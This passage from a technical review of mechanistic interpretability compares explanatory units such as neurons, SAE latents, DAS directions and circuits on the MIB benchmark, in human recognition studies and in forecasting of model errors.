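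They expect that better searches during training could make decompositions considerably more robust. VPD currently takes only three search steps per training step, and carries the r values over from one batch to the next to save computation. Models much larger than this 67-million-parameter one would probably need more steps and a larger network to predict causal importance, so the computation required could become a serious obstacle. Decomposing this model already took 400,000 training steps.

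Joining subcomponents into larger mechanisms is also unfinished. The researchers tried grouping subcomponents that tend to be needed at the same position, but did little to tune the method and rarely used the groups. This grouping would miss a mechanism whose parts act at different positions, such as an induction head. The graphs record how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from a graph without running the model.

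## Comparisons between units on the same tasks

Researchers usually test a unit on a behaviour that suits it. Six neurons explain "an" and induction heads explain repeated names, but neither result shows that a different unit would have done worse. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against larger and smaller units. In their example from neuroscience, some cells in the prefrontal cortex respond selectively during a task. Researchers who studied only those cells would not have found that they could also decode the task from the remaining ones.

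A fair comparison keeps the task, the model and the score the same and changes only the unit. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE latents this way on subject–verb agreement, and Bushnaq and colleagues compared parameter subcomponents with transcoders on ordinary text. Such comparisons are still uncommon. An explanation should reproduce, control and predict what the model does, but most of these comparisons test only one of the three.

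### Reproducing behaviour with nodes, edges and paths

MIB, the 2025 benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, tests different methods on the same tasks and scores them the same way. Its four main tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75 per cent of the answers right. A fifth model, InterpBench, is a small transformer that researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

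MIB has one track for circuits and another for variables. In the circuit track, each method supplies nine circuits for a task, containing from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the network. MIB replaces everything outside a circuit with its value on a paired prompt, calculates faithfulness, and plots it against the circuit's size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Suppose three circuits at evenly spaced sizes have a faithfulness of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. Their average faithfulness is 1.0, which would suggest a perfect match with the model, but their average distance from 1 is 0.27. CPR is suited to finding helpful parts, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on the task.

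*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the benchmark's baseline methods and for new entries in a competition based on the benchmark. The table compares edges with whole nodes in Llama-3.1-8B. The method estimated effects with integrated gradients in both cases.

| Task | CPR, edges | CPR, nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 2.08 | 0.42 |
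| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 1.05 | 1.87 |
| Science, easy | 1.04 | 0.26 |
| Science, hard | 0.98 | 0.26 |

Edges scored higher than nodes in eight of the 11 combinations of task and model, nodes scored higher in two, and one was a tie. This is partly explained by how MIB measures circuit size, which counts a node as all its outgoing edges. A head with 100 outgoing edges counts as much as 100 edges chosen from anywhere in the network, so every circuit of nodes is also a possible circuit of edges of the same size. A perfect search over edges could therefore never do worse than one over nodes. Where nodes scored higher, the method probably estimated the effects of edges badly.

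The CPR scores also show that many of these circuits exaggerate the behaviour. On indirect object identification in Gemma-2-2B, the same method for scoring edges reached a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. These results must come from different sets of circuits, because the first means an average faithfulness of 3.20 and the second requires faithfulness close to 1. The same edge scores can yield different circuits, presumably because a researcher can keep either the edges that most help the right answer or those with the largest effect in either direction. The comparison between edges and nodes therefore shows which unit better isolates the helpful parts, not which better describes the whole computation.

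Edge circuits also do well on CMD, where lower is better. On indirect object identification, the best baseline scored between 0.01 and 0.03 in each of the four language models, while random circuits scored about 0.7. But the result depends on the ablation used to find the circuit. In GPT-2 Small, one method scored 0.03 when it estimated the effects of edges using values from paired prompts, and 0.29 when it used averages. MIB tests circuits with paired prompts, so the first version had the advantage of using the same ablation in the search as in the test. This matches what Miller and colleagues found with their hand-built transformers.

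Isolating Path Effects, one of ten methods entered in the BlackboxNLP competition, finds circuits by scoring complete paths from the input to the logits. It removes one path's contribution, or replaces it with the one from a paired prompt, without disturbing other paths that share edges with it. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, it had a CMD of 0.02 (lower is better), as good as the best edge methods. In Qwen-2.5-0.5B it scored 0.57, compared with 0.01 for the best edge method and 0.72 for random circuits. Qwen has twice as many layers and so vastly more paths, which may be why the search failed. Paths give a more detailed explanation than edges, but this result suggests that good paths are much harder to find in deeper models.

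The other circuit entries kept edges as the unit and improved the search. One averaged the scores of several methods, which raised CPR on indirect object identification from 1.85 to 2.43 in GPT-2 Small. Another repeatedly resampled the prompts and discarded edges that helped on some samples and hurt on others. It achieved some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it scored 0.45, worse than a simple baseline's 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude there is no clear winner. The teams left many combinations of task and model untested, so their averages aren't comparable.

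### Swapping one variable at a time

The variable track tests whether editing part of an activation vector can control a model's answer. A researcher picks a variable that the model might represent, such as the country a city belongs to, and looks for the part of the vector that holds it. If the researcher has found the right part, replacing it with the corresponding part from another prompt should change the answer in a predictable way. This track adds a fifth task, RAVEL, which uses prompts such as "Paris is on the continent of". RAVEL is demanding because a city's country, continent and language are closely related, and a good edit should change one without changing the others.

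The best baseline was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions from examples of what an edit should do. The researcher first writes a simple algorithm for the task, with the variable as one of its steps. The algorithm gives the right answer for any combination of a base prompt and a value taken from a source prompt. DAS then uses gradient descent to adjust a set of perpendicular directions, the rows of a matrix Q, until the model gives that answer after the edit

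new = (I − QᵀQ) · base + QᵀQ · source

where base and source are the activation vectors from the two prompts. The model's weights don't change. Suppose Q is the single direction (0.6, 0.8), the base vector is (2, 1) and the source vector is (5, 0). Their values along Q are 2 and 3, so the edit adds one unit of Q to the base and gives (2.6, 1.8). This has the source's value along Q, and everything at right angles to Q is as it was. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of edits on test examples after which the model gives the algorithm's answer.

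MIB compares DAS with methods that divide the vector in a fixed way and learn only which parts to swap. These parts can be the vector's coordinates, its principal components or the latents of an SAE. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector. The table gives scores averaged over layers in Llama-3.1-8B, and its last two rows are competition entries that extend DAS.

| What the edit swaps | Continent | Country | Language | Carried 1 in addition | Position of the answer |
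|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 | 46 |
| Selected principal components | 62 | 48 | 53 | 37 | 53 |
| Selected SAE latents | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 | 58 |
| Selected coordinates | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 | 66 |
| Directions from DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 | 77 |
| DAS with a simple nonlinearity | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 | not tested |
| DAS with a small nonlinear network | 83 | 70 | 72 | not tested | 81 |

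DAS beat selected coordinates in 13 of the 14 combinations of variable and model. SAE latents did worse than coordinates in all 12 combinations where both were tested, although they were slightly ahead in three when each method used its best layer. So in these tests, training an SAE gave no overall advantage over using the vector's own coordinates.

MIB uses "neuron" for any coordinate of any hidden vector, and the vectors in this track come from the residual stream or from attention heads. So although this result is often described as SAEs failing to beat neurons, it doesn't show that MLP neurons are a good unit. The result is also worse for SAEs than that description suggests, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary and nobody expects them to have a meaning.

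The comparison gives an advantage to methods that start from a named variable. DAS trains directly on the kind of edit used in the test, while an SAE learns its latents without any information about which variable matters. An SAE might, for example, have a separate latent for each country, and the selection step would have to find them all. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether SAEs suggest concepts that nobody had thought to look for, which is their main attraction. Still, the results favour supervised directions for someone who already knows what they want to change and has examples of it.

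Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. In Gemma-2-2B, no method averaged more than 33 per cent for the carried 1, and swapping the whole vector gave 29 per cent. Either the methods missed the carry variable, or the model adds without using one. The multiple-choice results also need some caution because the private test set has only 50 questions, so each is worth two percentage points.

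### What a flexible map can prove

The nonlinear entries scored 8 to 12 points higher than DAS on the three RAVEL variables. But a high score is weaker evidence about the model when the method has more freedom.

Suppose a network receives two bits, a and b, and returns 1 if they differ. One algorithm stores a and then compares it with b. Another immediately computes whether the bits differ and then reports the result. The network has four hidden states, one for each possible input. A flexible map can relabel these states as the pairs (a, b). If a researcher swaps the first label between two inputs and converts the result back, the network is in the hidden state of a real input and gives the answer that the first algorithm predicts. Another map can relabel the same states by whether the bits differ and by the value of a, and the second algorithm then fits perfectly too. Both maps would work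 even if the network had only memorised four answers. DAS allows only rotations, which can't rearrange the states like this unless they already lie in a suitable pattern.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task, under a few conditions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer, and that every layer has some state that leads to each output. The network also needs enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. They argue that these conditions are roughly met in practice.

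Their experiments went further than the theorem by including models that couldn't do the task. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm for indirect object identification that first works out the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map scored close to 100 per cent throughout training. Linear maps came close to that only in the fully trained model.

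The flexibility of the map also changed where a variable appeared to be. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, linear maps easily found the result of a comparison in early layers but not in the third. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. A researcher using only linear maps might have concluded that the third layer no longer held the variable.

A map that is perfect for known inputs may still be useless on new ones. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and finding it may amount to memorising the data. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested their maps on different sets of names, accuracy was low. Testing on new inputs can therefore expose at least some false alignments. MIB's private test set for indirect object identification contains new names, but nobody entered a nonlinear method for that task.

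Another reply is to allow only linear maps. This is reasonable if independent evidence shows that the model stores the variable along a direction, but the success of linear maps alone doesn't justify it. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the maps may learn part of the task too. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can connect causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. This resembles the subspace illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. *Parasite Features* still recommends more flexible maps for difficult tasks where rotations fail, if researchers check that the connection is genuine.

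The theorem also revives an old philosophical argument that almost any physical system can be described as running almost any program. Philosophers had hoped to avoid this conclusion by requiring the system to respond correctly to interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that the theorem seems to defeat even this requirement. It also notes that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding some of the alignments they knew must exist. With one algorithm, which just copies its first input forward, even the nonlinear maps stayed near 50 per cent. So in practice a limited method can't fit everything, but researchers can't tell from this how much flexibility is safe.

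These objections don't show that the gains on MIB are false. The entry with a small nonlinear network did no better on RAVEL than the one with a simple nonlinearity, so extra flexibility probably isn't the main reason for the gains. The small network also runs only during training, so the finished map may be less flexible than its description suggests. Arad and colleagues still ask for more evidence that the model uses the learned features. Running the same methods on copies of the models with random weights would be a useful check. If the methods still scored well, their success would be weak evidence about the trained models.

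### What people can recognise

An explanation also has to make sense to people, and most of the field estimates this with language models. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) instead tested 481 people in three experiments on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images also activated it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

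One group of participants saw images for single neurons, and another saw images for directions from a learned dictionary. The researchers learned the dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorisation, not SAEs. The factorisation approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. For each of 80 neurons per model, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions in its layer from them, and kept the one that was most often the strongest.

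| Experiment | Correct, neurons | Correct, dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original design | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with matched subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with matched subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The original design has a flaw that earlier studies share. If the strongly activating images show fish and the others show monkeys, a participant can choose the fish without noticing which pattern the unit detects. In the later experiments, Colin and colleagues chose weakly activating images with subjects similar to those of the strongly activating ones. The dictionary's advantage in ResNet50 grew from about 5 to 9 points, but after inspecting the trials, they judged that the change had only partly fixed the problem.

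The choice of unit also changed which model looked easier to understand. With neurons, the two models were about equal. With dictionaries, ResNet50 was clearly ahead. The likely reason is that its patterns are spread over more neurons, which Colin and colleagues measured by scoring each dictionary direction d in a layer of p neurons:

alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries and ‖d‖₂ is its length. With four neurons, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. This fits the idea that ResNet50 has more superposition but, as with polysemantic neurons, doesn't prove it.

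*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* provides some of the best evidence for dictionaries, because it used human judgements and compared each neuron with a direction from the same layer. The directions also affected the classifiers' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, according to a gradient-based estimate. The advantage was modest, though, and people recognised the neurons' patterns in more than three-quarters of trials. The researchers built each dictionary from images that activated one neuron, so dictionaries learned from a whole layer might do better or worse. Neither classifier processes language. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also found neurons a poor unit in AlexNet, an older image model, where principal components did better.

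In MIB, by contrast, principal components did worse than raw coordinates at changing a language model's answers. The models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a unit that people find easy to recognise needn't be the best for controlling a model.

### Forecasting behaviour on new inputs

Few studies choose an explanation first and then use it to predict what a model will do. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, participants predicted a unit's activation, not the classifier's output. Researchers usually test automatic descriptions of neurons and latents in a similar way. Joshi and colleagues point out that predicting when a feature is active doesn't show what the feature causes.

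The most direct test of forecasting used supervised directions. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether directions found on familiar prompts could predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be wrong on unfamiliar ones. Across five tasks, they changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the wording, the language or the format of prices. These changes lowered the model's accuracy, for example from 98 to 83 per cent on indirect object identification when the names came from another language.

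Their main method, counterfactual simulation, assumes that the model will be right if it goes through the same steps as on prompts it has already answered correctly. For indirect object identification, the important variable is whether the right name came first or second. The method works as follows:

1. Use DAS on familiar prompts to find the directions that hold this variable.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record the activation along those directions.
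3. Insert that part of the activation into several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.
4. Check whether the model now chooses the name in the corresponding position in each of them.

If the inserted activation usually leads to consistent answers, the method predicts a correct answer on the new prompt. If the answers are inconsistent, the model probably hasn't computed the variable properly, and the method predicts a mistake.

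The researchers scored forecasts by how often a randomly chosen correct answer ranked above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With names from another language, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, the model's own confidence scored 0.767, and a classifier trained on the activations at the last prompt token scored 0.607. With a different currency format in a task about price ranges, the three methods scored 0.856, 0.631 and 0.627, in the same order. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten kinds of change.

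This is strong evidence that finding a variable the model uses can help with prediction, because the competing methods did well on familiar prompts but lost accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The classifier at the last token, for example, had scored 0.955 on the familiar price prompts. The advantage was smaller where researchers knew less about the mechanism. On multiple-choice exam questions with distracting text added, counterfactual simulation scored 0.810, compared with 0.770 for the model's confidence.

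The forecasts cover only whether an answer will be right, not what a wrong answer will be. They also require the model's activations on the new prompt, so a written explanation alone is not enough to make them. Directions that gave better control generally gave better forecasts, but this did not hold when control was nearly perfect. Some directions in early layers changed the answer reliably but predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They propose using forecasts to choose between directions that give equally good control.

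Evidence for the other units is more scattered. The best comes from the bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model and from McCoy and colleagues' tests on unseen pairs of words and roles. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's descriptions of single weights predict where a weight matters, but not what the model will output.

Forecasts of what a model will do after an edit are even rarer. Ameisen and colleagues made the clearest ones, using attribution graphs to predict the effects of suppressing latents, with mixed success. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how their emoticon edit to a model's weights affected other text, but only after making the edit. No study has yet used neurons, directions, circuits and weights to make the same forecasts about the same model.

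### The units side by side

The table gives some of the strongest evidence for each unit. The results come from different tasks and models, so they can't be ranked. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Unit | Reproduce | Control | Predict | Largest model tested | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | About 200 reproduce subject–verb agreement | Suppressing "Texas" neurons changes which capital the model names | Descriptions predict when a neuron is active | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | A full prediction can need hundreds of thousands |
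| SAE latents | Circuits for agreement are about as small as those of neurons | Swaps work less often than swaps of raw coordinates | Labels predict when a latent is active, but also do so in random networks | GPT-4 (one layer) | The latents change with the size of the dictionary |
| Directions chosen with supervision or assumed roles | An equation for words and roles beats random placement on five of six tasks | The model responds as intended to 90% of edits to words and roles | DAS directions help to forecast mistakes on unfamiliar prompts | GPT-OSS-20b | Researchers must name the variables or roles in advance |
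| Single weights and sparse factors | Sparse factors give smaller circuits than transcoders at similar loss | Patterns designed from weights make a classifier see a 3 | 15% of weights in a sparse model have descriptions that hold up on new text | Qwen3.5-27B | Most weights in ordinary models have no short description |
| Parameter subcomponents | About 205 per token raise the loss from 2.71 to 2.94 | One edit makes emoticons look surprised | Little evidence beyond single examples | 67 million parameters | Removing "unneeded" pieces in the worst combination ruins the output |
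| Paths | Without error nodes, half of next-token predictions match | Swapping "Texas" for "California" gives "Sacramento" | Graphs roughly rank the effects of ablations | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Graphs leave out the causes of attention and contain large errors |
| Circuits | Edge circuits closely match the model on several MIB tasks | An edit that promotes plural verbs in one sentence can do the opposite in another | A circuit predicted mistakes with brackets in long lists | Llama-3.1-8B | Different circuits can give the same answers |
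| Attention heads and patterns | 26 heads recover 87% of the preference for the right name | Redirecting attention changes "Yes" to "No" | A head's label can miss limits, such as years after 1986 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A pattern doesn't show why a head attended or what it copied |
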